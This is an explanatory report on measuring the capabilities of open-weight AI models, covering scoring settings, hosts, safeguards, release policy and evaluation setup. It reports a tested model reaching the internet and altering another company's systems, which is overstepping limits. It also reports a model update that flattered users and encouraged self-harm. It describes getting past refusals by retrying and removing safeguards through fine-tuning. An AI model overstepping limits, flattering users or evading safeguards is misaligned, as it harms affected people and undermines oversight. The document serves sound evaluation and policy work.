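# Measuring the capability of AI models whose weights can be downloaded

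## What open weights are and what a capability score claims

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training, and together with its published design they are enough to run it. Most of these models are large language models, which take in text, and often images, and produce text, code or commands to other software. Firms in China, the United States and Europe publish them on sites such as Hugging Face. People can use a closed model only through an app or programming interface that its developer controls.

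Security teams, governments, forecasters, and companies that want to run a model on their own machines all need to know how capable open-weight models are, and they usually start from benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the results. A model's score depends on much besides its weights, and anyone who has the weights can change them.

### From training to a running model

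Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing and code. In post-training, the developer trains it further with examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. This teaches the model to follow instructions, use tools, stay on track during long tasks and decline some requests. Anyone who has the weights and can pay for the computing can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new data or tasks.

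Work after pretraining can change a model a great deal. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* that the Beijing company Moonshot AI built its recent Kimi K3.1 Pro from the earlier Kimi K3. Moonshot ran reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields of work and replaced some of the network's layers with ones that need less computation. On Agent Arena, which uses real users' sessions to estimate how much better than average a model does, K3 scored +0.9% and K3.1 Pro scored +5.1%. Figures OpenAI published on its own models also suggest that work after pretraining matters a great deal. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reads them as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart. On his reading, nearly all of OpenAI's progress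 in that period came from post-training and the move to models that reason at length before answering. The researcher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts but does not rule out.

"Base model" has two meanings. Developers often use the term for a model before post-training. In discussions of where a model came from, it means the model whose weights another developer started from. The term has this second meaning below unless otherwise noted.

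A model has to run on some computer, and whoever operates that computer is its host. Many customers reach a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests to the host's machines and receive answers without access to the weights. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes local hosting on one's own hardware, self-hosting (which also covers rented cloud machines) and managed hosting, where another organisation runs the infrastructure. The largest models are much harder to run than to download. IT之家 put the K3.1 Pro files at about 5.6 terabytes in 16-bit precision and about 1.4 terabytes even after heavy compression, too large for a single machine with consumer graphics cards. Many users of an open-weight model will therefore still go through a host.

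Calling a model open-weight claims less than calling it open-source. A fully open-source release would also include the training data and code, under a licence that lets people use everything as they like. Weights alone let people run and alter a model but not rebuild it, and the licence may carry conditions. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* describes two conditions in Moonshot's licence: a company that sells the model as a service and bills more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement, and very large products must display the model's name.

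Compared with an API, having the weights mostly adds the freedom to change the model. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reviewed more than 250 publications that used open models in ways that required the weights, and compared them with more than 130 that used closed models. It sorted the uses into eight kinds. Five were possible only with the weights, including compressing a model and combining it with another. Two, fine-tuning and studying a model's internals, mostly required them. Only prompting, which means giving the model inputs and looking at its outputs, worked equally well on closed models. Ordinary benchmarking uses only prompting, so it leaves most of what a downloader could do untested.

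### Capability, propensity and risk

Capability is what a model can do under stated conditions. Propensity is what it tends to do when it has the choice, such as refusing a request or taking a step nobody asked for. Risk is the chance and size of harm, which depends on the model, the people who use it and the defences they meet.

A finding from October 2026 shows the difference between capability, propensity and risk. Software makers often publish the code of a security fix some time before the repaired program reaches users, and in that interval an attacker can study the fix to find the hole. *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from the research institute Epoch AI, reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working one-click exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. This result, including the price,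 describes a capability. It does not show whether GLM-5.3 would write an exploit for a stranger who asked plainly or would refuse, which is a matter of propensity. The risk to Firefox users depends on how many people have the weights, the money and the will to attack, and on how long Mozilla, the browser's maker, takes to ship its fixes. If every fix reached every user on the day its code was published, this line of attack would be almost useless, even though the model's capability and propensity would be unchanged.

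Evaluators easily mistake low propensity for low capability. If a model refuses half the questions on a hacking test, it gets a low score, and evaluators cannot tell from the score alone whether it could have answered them. This mistake is more serious with open weights, because a user may be able to train the model to stop refusing.

### Everything else that goes into a score

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, combines nine evaluations into an Intelligence Index. It ran the closed model Claude Opus 5.5 at several effort settings, which control how much work the model does before it answers. The model scored 35 on the index at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, while the cost per task rose from $0.98 to $10.04. Both scores came from weights with the same name, and the 23-point gap between them is almost twice the 12 points that then separated Opus 5.5 from the best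 model whose developer had promised to open its weights.

Access to tools can reverse how models rank. A model gets tools through a scaffold, the program around it that also lets it work in repeated steps. In Moonshot's own results, which IT之家 reproduced, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 51.1% without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, behind the closed models Claude Opus 5.5 (59.8%), Claude Fable 5.1 (57.6%) and GPT-6 Astra (53.6%). With tools, it scored 70.0% and led all three. Scores also depend on how attempts are counted. On ZeroBench, a test of visual reasoning, K3.1 Pro averaged 29.8% over five attempts, but scored 39.0% when a question counted as solved if any of the five attempts succeeded.

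Different testers running the same benchmark get somewhat different scores. Terminal-Bench-Science consists of 70 research tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, Artificial Analysis reported 34%, Amazon (2026) 35.7% in its own runs, and Moonshot 38.1%. Each task is worth about 1.4 points, so the highest and lowest scores differ by about three tasks. For GPT-6 Astra, the same three testers reported 63%, 67.9% and 68.1%. All of them therefore found a gap of about 30 points between the two models. That gap is much more reliable than a difference of three or four points between scores from two different tables.

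Safeguards belong on the list as well. Some are refusals trained into the weights, and others are filters and account controls that a host runs around the model. Solaiman and colleagues point out that an interface can hide these outer safeguards, so content filters can distort users' impression of how well the model performs. A usable report of a score therefore names the model and its version, the settings, the scaffold, the budget in money or attempts, and the safeguards in force.

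### Four things a score may describe

The *hosted-service score* describes what customers get from the developer's own service, with its filters, hidden instructions and hardware. It is normally the only score an outsider can obtain for a closed model, and it can also be the only one for a model that is about to become open-weight. When Artificial Analysis gave Kimi K3.1 Pro 46 points on 27 October 2026, Moonshot had opened its API but not yet published the weights, so the score described a service that Moonshot still controlled.

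The *as-published score* describes the downloaded files, run with the settings that the developer recommends. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, used this approach to compare open models over time. It served each model with the software and hardware in use when the model came out, and took the sampling settings (which govern how much chance enters the output) from the developer's documentation. "The downloaded files" can be ambiguous, because a developer may publish several versions of a model. Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo* reports that Amazon published its Ergo model at three levels of numerical precision, and that the smallest version needs four of Nvidia's GB300 processors while the full one needs sixteen. Testers should state which version they ran.

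A *best-effort score* measures what the same unaltered weights can do when an evaluator works to improve the result with better prompts, better tools, more attempts and a larger budget per task. Researchers call this work elicitation. The exploit finding is close to a best-effort score, since it concerns what somebody could get out of GLM-5.3 for about $1,000 each time.

The last possibility is the strongest version that someone could make by changing the weights within a given budget. Write w for the published weights, m for a way of modifying them, and S for the best-effort score on some fixed test. Then

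C(B) = the maximum of S(m(w)) over all modifications m that cost no more than B.

The capability score is the highest score among the unchanged model and every model that a person with budget B could make by changing its weights, with each tested as well as possible. Fine-tuning is the usual change, but merging the weights with those of another model also counts. B has to cover everything the person spends. Solaiman and colleagues note that human labour and time, as well as computing, are often costly when adapting a model.

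C(B) never falls as B grows, because every modification possible within a smaller budget is also possible within a larger one. If every change to the weights uses some of the budget, C(0) is the best-effort score. Nobody can try every modification, so an experiment gives only a lower bound on C(B), which is the score of the best version the evaluator made within that budget. Each test has its own C(B), because training that makes a model better at finding software flaws may not make it better at chemistry.

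Moonshot removed offensive-security material from the training data and practice environments of K3.1 Pro. The model then solved 81% of the problems on the company's internal test xdev-bench-hard, against 90.5% for an unfiltered version. Both figures come from Moonshot, and IlSoftware.it's *Arriva Kimi K3.1 Pro, coding avanzato e pesi aperti* notes that nobody has independently verified them. If they are accurate, C(0) on that test is at least 81%. They don't show what budget a downloader would need to regain the missing 9.5 points, because Moonshot trained the unfiltered version itself instead of making it by altering the published files. In the results that IT之家 reproduced, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, another open-weight model, scored 85.7% on the same test, so an attacker who wanted more than 81% on tasks like these could have downloaded that model and used it unmodified.

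That comparison matters more as B increases, because somebody with enough money could start from a different open-weight model or train a new one. At that point, C(B) reflects the budget more than the weights. C(B) informs a decision about publishing a particular model when B is a sum that a plausible attacker has and the evaluator compares the result with what the attacker could achieve with the same sum but without that model.

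Different readers need different scores. A buyer who will rent the model wants the hosted-service score, along with the price and speed of the service. A buyer who will download it wants the as-published score at a precision that fits on the firm's hardware. A defender, such as Mozilla's security team, has to plan for determined attackers, and so needs the best-effort score and C(B) for budgets that criminals or states would spend. A regulator mainly needs C(B), estimated before publication if possible, because the developer cannot recall existing copies. A forecaster can use any of the four scores but has to use the same one for every model and be careful with dates. For example, K3.1 Pro had a public score in October, but nobody outside Moonshot could alter the model until the weights came out on 4 November.

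### The leading open-weight models in December 2026

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on 3 December 2026 with 337 points on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a scale for comparing models over time. Amazon Ergo, released two days earlier, was the best open-weight model from the United States with 323, and the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. On Artificial Analysis's separate Intelligence Index, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 were tied behind K3.1 Pro at 32 in late October, before Ergo appeared. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Mistral has since published the weights of its Large 4 model too. K3.1 Pro does not lead on every measure. Amazon scored Ergo at 65.4 and K3.1 Pro at 58.6 on software tasks drawn from its own businesses. In the anonymous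 user votes that IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) tabulated for the last week of November, the older Kimi K3 scored 1488 and K3.1 Pro 1483, a difference within the margin of error.

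## What changes when the developer no longer controls access

Until 4 November 2026, Moonshot could refuse a customer access to Kimi K3.1 Pro, block a request, study the traffic, alter the model or switch it off. When it published the weights that day, it gave up those powers over every downloaded copy. People who assess how much harm a closed model could do often rely on the developer having such powers. For an open-weight model, they have to work out how much of each power remains after publication.

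### What the developer gives up

A developer can still release an open-weight model in stages before publishing the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes a period of partial access in which the developer watches for unexpected uses and can still change its safeguards or plans. A short period may miss serious faults. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) recounts an incident with Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model from Meta. During cybersecurity testing, the model reached the internet through a configuration error by the testing firm Irregular and altered another company's internal systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August 2026, almost four weeks after opening the model's API. If Meta had published the weights in July instead, the disclosure would have come too late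 to affect the copies already in circulation.

A test can inform the decision to publish a model's weights only if it finishes before publication, but later tests still help the people who defend computer systems. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, does some of its testing after publication. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* announced that AISI would test Kimi K3 once Moonshot had published the weights.

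Identity checks let a developer decide who gets a model. Anthropic used this kind of control in April 2026, when it warned that its Mythos model was good at finding software vulnerabilities and strictly limited the release, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. A company that hosts an open-weight model can also check its customers, but anyone it turns away can go to another host or download the weights. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that only vetted people will use the model, because the user may be anyone who can pay for the computing.

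Filters check the text going into and out of a model and block what looks harmful. Casper and colleagues think publishing filters alongside the weights can be very valuable, but point out that anyone running the model can trivially disable the filters. Refusals trained into the weights take a little more effort to remove, though MacCarthy says this takes minutes in some cases. A test with the filters on measures one host's service, and a test of the unaltered weights measures a model that an attacker could still alter. Neither result supports a claim about harm that assumes the safeguards will stay in place.

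Bans matter to an evaluation because they limit how often a user can try. During its hacking tests AISI met occasional refusals from DeepSeek V4-Pro, mainly in reverse engineering, which means working out how a finished program functions without its source code. AISI got past them by repeating the refused tasks a few times. On a closed service, a user who keeps sending forbidden requests may lose the account. On a private machine each retry costs only computing. Suppose a model refuses a request nine times in ten, and that each attempt is independent of the others. The chance of getting at least one answer in 20 attempts is

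1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88.

A refusal rate of 90% on the first attempt gives little protection against someone willing to ask 20 times. Evaluators of open-weight models should report refusals over many attempts.

Misuse monitoring is the hardest of these functions to replace. The developer of a closed model can count the people who asked for help with an attack, or at least those its detectors caught. Nobody has such a count for privately run copies, so an evaluator has to build an estimate from parts. Let N be the number of people who would attempt a certain crime with the model's help, p₁ the chance that one of them succeeds with the model, and p₀ the chance of success without it. The expected number of additional successful crimes is

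N × (p₁ − p₀).

A controlled experiment can estimate the difference between p₁ and p₀, for instance by giving the model to one group of volunteers and only ordinary tools to another. It cannot measure N, which has to come from police work, intelligence about known attackers, or judgement. If the estimate of N is ten times too high, so is the result. Evaluators should therefore publish the measured difference separately from their guess at N, so readers can substitute their own.

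Casper and colleagues use two OpenAI models to illustrate when a developer can patch or withdraw a model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the closed model then behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. A developer can publish repaired weights, but an attacker who prefers the faulty version will keep it. An evaluator therefore has to treat any flaw in published weights as permanent and allow for future tools that will make those weights more capable.

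Taking a model off download sites has some effect. MacCarthy argues that a government ban could reach sites like Hugging Face and the large cloud companies, and so push a dangerous model underground. He also quotes the journalist Tony Peng, who replies that published weights spread around the world within minutes and that a ban in one country would stop only law-abiding users there. Both can be right if they are describing different people. Withdrawal may well deter a casual user, but somebody planning a serious attack can look for an existing copy. An estimate of what determined attackers could do should therefore not be lowered because a model has been withdrawn.

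The developer also loses its ordinary records of how much people use the model and for what. Those records help it choose realistic test tasks and notice when a new kind of use becomes common. Each host records only its own traffic.

### The objection that closed models leak too

MacCarthy objects to treating open-weight models as a separate case. He points out that fine-tuning can remove a closed model's safety features, and that people can get round its safeguards by distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. Experiments support the point about fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues note that several published demonstrations of harmful fine-tuning used closed developers' own customisation services. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter defending open models, argues that attackers can breach or misuse closed models, and that these models can fail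 in ways outsiders cannot detect. Users can also jailbreak a closed model by finding a prompt that gets past its safeguards.

The usual argument is that attacks on a closed model cost more and are easier to detect and repair. A jailbreak has to get past the host's filters as well as the model's refusals. Distillation requires collecting many answers from the closed model and training a second model on them. This gives the attacker a copy of some of the original's abilities but leaves the original's safeguards in place. Someone with the weights of an open model doesn't have to get past a host's filters or train a copy.

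Attacks on a closed model also pass through the developer's own service, where they leave traces that the developer can find and respond to. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports that in October 2026 Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation. Western developers have also begun to hide their models' written reasoning, which makes the outputs less useful for training. DeepSeek reportedly has to deal with this. Developers have no comparable way to protect weights that people already hold.

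The reply has limits. If someone steals a closed model's weights, the developer loses control of that copy just as if it had published them, and independent testers still have no copy to examine. Detection is also only as good as the developer's monitoring, which outsiders can rarely check. The objection is therefore sound against the claim that closed models are safe because they are closed. Both kinds of model need tests against determined attackers, but the developer of a closed model can still act on a bad result, and its safeguards may be better or worse a month later. Evaluators of an open-weight model can't count on later repairs.

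### What evaluators gain

Published weights do not change. A company can update a closed model without announcing it, so a researcher who repeats a test may unknowingly be testing a different version. *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026) restricts its experiments to four open-weight models for this reason, and gives version identifiers so that other researchers can run the same ones. AISI also considers it a benefit that providers cannot alter or discontinue an open-weight model once people are using it.

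Testers need to record exactly which model files they used. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that the delivery company DoorDash checks model files with cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different code. Testers can publish the hashes with their results. If a second team gets a different score from files with the same hashes, the weights were identical, so the difference must come from the software, hardware, settings or chance.

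Testers who have the weights can also read the intermediate values that the network computes on the way to an answer, change some of them, and see what happens to the output. CSET's *The Use of Open Models in Research* found that some developers of closed models allow fine-tuning or a limited view of the internals, but that these services are generally less useful to researchers. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek R1, whose release allowed outsiders to do safety research on a model close to the frontier. Some of the work of AISI's Model Transparency team requires the weights.

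Testers can keep their questions private by running downloaded weights on their own machines. To test a closed model, they have to send the questions to the developer's servers and trust the developer not to store them or train on them. Privacy is especially useful for held-out benchmarks and for government tests whose questions are themselves sensitive. Testers who rent the model from a host lose this privacy, because the host receives the questions. AISI avoided the original developers' services for the open-weight models in its hacking study, although that alone does not establish who ran the machines.

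Many open-weight models are also cheap to run, so testers can afford more repetitions. AISI let each model use up to 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) on one simulated attack against a company network. At developers' advertised prices, a full run cost about $85 with the closed models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, about $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI warns that its real computing costs for the open models may have been different.

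These gains make it harder to compare open and closed models fairly. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of weaknesses in safety evaluation, recommends that such comparisons acknowledge how much less testers can observe in a closed model. If both models refuse the same request, a tester can confirm that the open one did so without an outside filter, but the closed one's refusal may have come from its weights or from a filter. The source matters to anyone asking what would happen if the filter failed.

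### Who tests before publication

Developers have made little use of their last chance to test. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that most current evaluation practices were designed for closed models and miss risks specific to open weights. They propose four approaches, which they call "proportional evaluation". They also checked 37 families of open-weight models, released between the start of 2025 and April 2026, against these approaches. One family met all four, and most met none.

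"Most" of 37 means at least 19, so no more than 17 families can have met some of the approaches but not all. The count covers only how models were evaluated, so a family that met none of the four may still be harmless, particularly if its models are weak. Still, the count is good reason to doubt that a typical developer's safety results from this period cover what a downloader could do. Stephen Casper, lead author of the paper on open technical problems, is also one of the RAND paper's four authors, so the two papers are not independent assessments of the field.

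A government could do the testing instead. In the United States, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* (Coleman, 2026) explains that the order provided for secret benchmarks to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", and required agencies to design a voluntary review for them. A developer can give the government a model for up to 30 days before release so that officials can test its hacking abilities. The order forbids treating the review as a licence.

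On 4 August officials described the new framework to AI companies in private meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports, citing several people briefed on the meetings, that the framework covered only closed models that were among the most advanced and posed a risk to national security. The Straits Times, also relying on unnamed sources, wrote that officials had told American companies that the review would not cover Chinese open-weight models. CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) said the exclusion of open models applied "at least for now", and the White House did not answer CNN's request for comment.

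Eight days later, WIRED reported a change of plan. Its sources, including a White House official, said the administration would include open models once they matched the strongest closed systems, such as Mythos and GPT-5.6. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) described this as a reversal, or at least a softening, of the position from earlier in the month. iXBT's *Белый дом готовит проверки открытых ИИ-моделей до релиза* (2026) stressed that this was only a plan and that the administration had published no revised text, capability thresholds or list of models.

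The matter remained unsettled. On 10 September the White House had still not released the framework it finalised in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October the administration reportedly dropped an earlier request that American developers not share unreleased models with AISI. Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, which cites the Telegraph newspaper for this, adds that a new presidential task force had said developers must report security incidents. Sharing with AISI could give an American open-weight model an outside test before publication, but neither the reversal nor the reporting requirement extends the American review. In November a congressional report warned about the national security risks of Chinese open-weight models. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance asked lawmakers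 to keep open-weight models available, according to Dille (2026), *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*.

Even an extended review might miss the models that matter most, because it depends on developers volunteering and Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". MacCarthy would require any model sold in the United States to comply with American safety rules. For now, readers should not assume that an open-weight model has passed a government test before release unless the developer or the government says so.

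### Following a model after release

Download counts are the easiest evidence to get. They show interest in a model, and can show whether it is rising or falling, but they are a poor measure of use. An automated system may download the same files many times, and someone may download a model and never run it. A cloud company may download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers.

Data from hosting services measure actual use more closely. Uren cites figures from OpenRouter, an American service that passes customers' requests to different models. In August 2026, 60% of its American traffic, measured in tokens, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. His source, a congressional report, warns that such data could "drastically understate" how common Chinese open-weight models are, because they leave out everyone who runs the weights privately. The data also cover only one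 company's customers, who chose a service built for switching between models and may differ from other users.

The congressional investigators questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, to learn about some of the private use. They found that Anysphere had built its own closed coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Three companies are too few to estimate market share, but the inquiry confirmed that a model can be used commercially inside a product with a different name.

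Published research also shows which models are used, since scientists normally name them. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that among academic papers that used a single family of models, 22.0% used Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and only 0.7% used gpt-oss, even though its larger version is downloaded millions of times a month. Some of that difference may be because OpenAI released gpt-oss only in August 2025. Qwen also appeared in 62.1% of the 2026 papers that compared several families, but this is weaker evidence of use because the researchers may have included it only for comparison.

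Surveys of forks can show how people are modifying a model. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025), a talk from November 2025, reported about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that their makers had explicitly fine-tuned to lack safeguards. Anyone can find them by searching for "uncensored" or "abliterated". Such a search misses forks with other names and forks that nobody uploaded, but it shows that many people can remove safeguards and that others can simply download the result.

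Testing all these forks is much harder than counting them. Casper and colleagues cite the number of models, their differences in design, the constant arrival of new ones, and the computing needed for any test that involves further fine-tuning. Random sampling can still miss dangerous forks. Suppose an evaluator tests 100 of the 7,000 at random and finds none that does better than its original on a dangerous task. With 95% confidence, up to about 3% of the 7,000, or roughly 210 models, could still do better, and an attacker needs only one. It makes more sense to start with forks whose makers report extra training on relevant tasks, and then test the most popular ones.

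There is reason to retest a model when C(B), the best score that anyone could reach by altering the weights within a budget B, may have risen. This can happen even though the published weights stay the same. A new fine-tuning method or a strong new fork adds to the possible modifications, a better scaffold can raise the score of every version, and cheaper computing lets the same budget buy more. Evidence that someone has used the model in a real attack beyond its measured ability is also a reason to retest, because the first test may have missed something.

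GLM-5.2's result in AISI's study is a good candidate for retesting. In a simulated attack of 32 steps, the model kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to follow a long plan, and had made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models. The same model might get further with a scaffold that manages long plans better. An evaluator who tries one should first repeat the old test with the old scaffold, to check that the original result still holds, and then change only the scaffold. Retesting becomes less urgent once a more capable open-weight model is available at a similar cost, since an attacker would probably choose that one.

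## Serving the weights and running the tests

Someone who tests an open-weight model usually has to set up a service to run it before sending it questions, whereas a closed model's developer has already set one up. A mistake in the setup can look just like a weakness in the model.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is a good case to follow because its appendix sets out most of the choices a tester has to make. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the US government's counterpart to AISI. Z.ai released the model on 16 June, and the report is dated 8 July.

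### Fixing the exact version

A downloaded model comes with weights and a chat template, a short program that arranges the instructions, the user's messages and tool results into the single text that the model continues. Serving software loads the weights, applies the template and answers requests. A fault in the template or the serving software can severely impair a model's performance even when its weights are intact.

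The vLLM post *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes several such faults that an engineer met when running Moonshot's Kimi K2 on vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program. Over about 4,000 test requests, Moonshot's own service produced 1,286 valid tool calls, and the engineer's copy produced 218. The main cause was that the prompt lacked a final marker to signal the start of the model's turn. Without it, the model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of answering. vLLM also garbled empty messages in the conversation history and discarded tool calls whose labels differed slightly from Moonshot's format. After Moonshot corrected its template files, a new run produced about 1,000 valid calls (the post gives both 971 and 1,007).

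The weights did not change, so a tester who had recorded only their hash could not have explained the improvement. The record also needs to include the hardware and the versions of the serving software, the template and other configuration files.

More than 300 tool calls still failed after the repair, some because the model called tools that the request had not offered. Moonshot's service has a component called the Enforcer that prevents such calls, and vLLM had no equivalent. Moonshot's score for its hosted service therefore measures the weights and the Enforcer together, while people who download the model get only the weights.

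### Choosing whose machines to use

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud servers rather than through an API from Z.ai or another company. It warns that tests through those APIs might give different results, especially on security and safeguards. Measurements of companies that host models support this warning.

In August 2025, Artificial Analysis ran the 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, 32 times on each of eleven hosts of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the results. Six hosts scored 93.3%, Amazon 83.3%, Microsoft's Azure 80.0% and CompactifAI 36.7%. A Microsoft employee traced Azure's result to an old version of vLLM that ignored the requested reasoning effort and ran everything at medium. After the fix, Azure also scored 93.3%. CompactifAI sells heavily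 compressed versions of open models, which probably explains its low score, although its press release had claimed that these versions keep the original accuracy.

Epoch AI made a similar comparison on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. With GLM-4.6, an older Z.ai model, the best of 15 hosts scored around 80% and the worst below 40%, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. Much of this spread has little to do with the weights. Epoch retried failed requests up to three times and then marked them wrong, so an overloaded server lowered the score. Some hosts cut answers short or allowed less output than they advertised. Epoch also found that hosts served GLM-4.6, then new, noticeably worse than established models, which is a problem because people most want independent scores just after a release.

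Hosts also differ in how often a model's tool calls are correctly formatted. In November 2025, Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* tested this for Kimi K2 Thinking. All the tool calls had the required format on Moonshot's service and on Fireworks, compared with 95.5% with the serving program SGLang and about 87% with vLLM and on the host Parasail. Moonshot sells access to its own service, so it has a reason to publicise its rivals' faults, but the tests by Artificial Analysis and Epoch, which did not involve Moonshot, also found large differences between hosts.

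A host may also change the model deliberately to save money. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a way to check for this from the outside. The tester sends the same prompts to the host and to a trusted copy, collects several answers to each, and calculates

D = (average similarity of two trusted answers) + (average similarity of two host answers) − 2 × (average similarity of one trusted answer and one host answer).

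The similarity of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same token or character. If both sets come from the same model, D should be close to zero. The tester works out how large D can get by chance and reports a difference only if D exceeds that level.

In simulations with about ten answers per prompt, the test detected a median of 77.4% of changes such as compression or hidden watermarks. In the summer of 2024, the researchers tested 31 hosted versions of Meta's Llama models, for less than $1 per audit, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. One of Perplexity's versions was about as far from the original as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. A version that differs from the original is not necessarily worse, and this distance was only moderately related to differences in accuracy on coding problems. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together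 AI, one of the hosts that passed every test.

A dishonest host can defeat this check. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) mixed answers from a compressed model into those from the original. When one answer in five came from the compressed model, the test did no better than chance. A host could also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the real model. Cai and colleagues think the most robust defence is hardware that certifies which program and weights it is running. In their trial, using this hardware reduced output under heavy load by less than 3%, but a tester can use it only if the host offers it.

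The choice of prompts matters as well. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) studied a host that secretly replaces a 16-bit model with a 4-bit copy for some requests. Let ε be the share of requests that go to the copy, q the chance that an answer from the copy gives it away, and δ the acceptable chance of missing the fraud. The number of requests needed is about

m = ln(1/δ) / (εq).

With prompts that allow many different answers, q, the chance that the test flags a swapped request, was 0.42 for a very small Qwen model. At that rate, if the host swaps one request in ten, 72 requests give about a 95% chance of catching it. With more predictable prompts, q was 0.06, close to the test's false alarm rate, so the test could barely detect the swap.

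Testers who run the weights themselves avoid these problems, but they need the hardware and have to find any faults alone. Otherwise, the developer's own service is the obvious reference, though Epoch AI notes that such services often protect customers' data less well than third-party hosts do. That rules out the developer's service for some private benchmarks.

### Choosing the precision

A model's weights are numbers that can be stored with more or fewer bits. They are often published at sixteen bits each (FP16). FP8 uses eight, which halves the memory the weights need, and some compressed versions use four. Rounding the weights to fewer bits changes them slightly, and together these changes may affect the model's answers.

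CAISI tested the FP8 version of GLM-5.2 because a listing on OpenRouter suggested that Z.ai serves the same version to its own customers. This is a sensible choice for estimating what users normally get. Someone who wanted the model's best possible score would also have to try the FP16 version.

Cai and colleagues compared five older models with their FP8 versions on MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K and MATH (mathematics), and GPQA-Diamond. Each cell gives the original model's score in per cent, then the FP8 version's.

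| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8 → 62.3 | 65.4 → 61.6 | 20.4 → 15.2 | 22.6 → 20.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.1 → 58.7 | 36.0 → 32.3 | 9.0 → 7.6 | 21.6 → 22.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 71.9 → 71.9 | 81.8 → 79.5 | 33.3 → 32.6 | 28.8 → 27.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.2 → 77.8 | 88.4 → 87.5 | 35.6 → 35.6 | 29.6 → 33.2 |
| Qwen2 72B | 82.2 → 82.0 | 86.8 → 86.9 | 37.4 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 31.1 |

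The two large models lost almost nothing. Llama 3 70B gained 3.7 points on GPQA-Diamond, more likely by chance than because of rounding. The small models seem to have lost several points in mathematics, but the evidence is weak. For the FP8 versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, the paper reports no variation between four runs on the last three benchmarks. The researchers sampled answers with some randomness, so four separate runs should have varied, and these scores may come from one run each.

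All five models date from 2023 or 2024 and give fairly short answers. Models like GLM-5.2 can reason for tens of thousands of tokens, so small errors have more room to build up. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* introduces a later set of checks for hosts. It includes the 2025 AIME because, according to Moonshot, the long answers on that test expose losses from quantisation that short benchmarks don't show.

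### Applying the developer's settings and prompt

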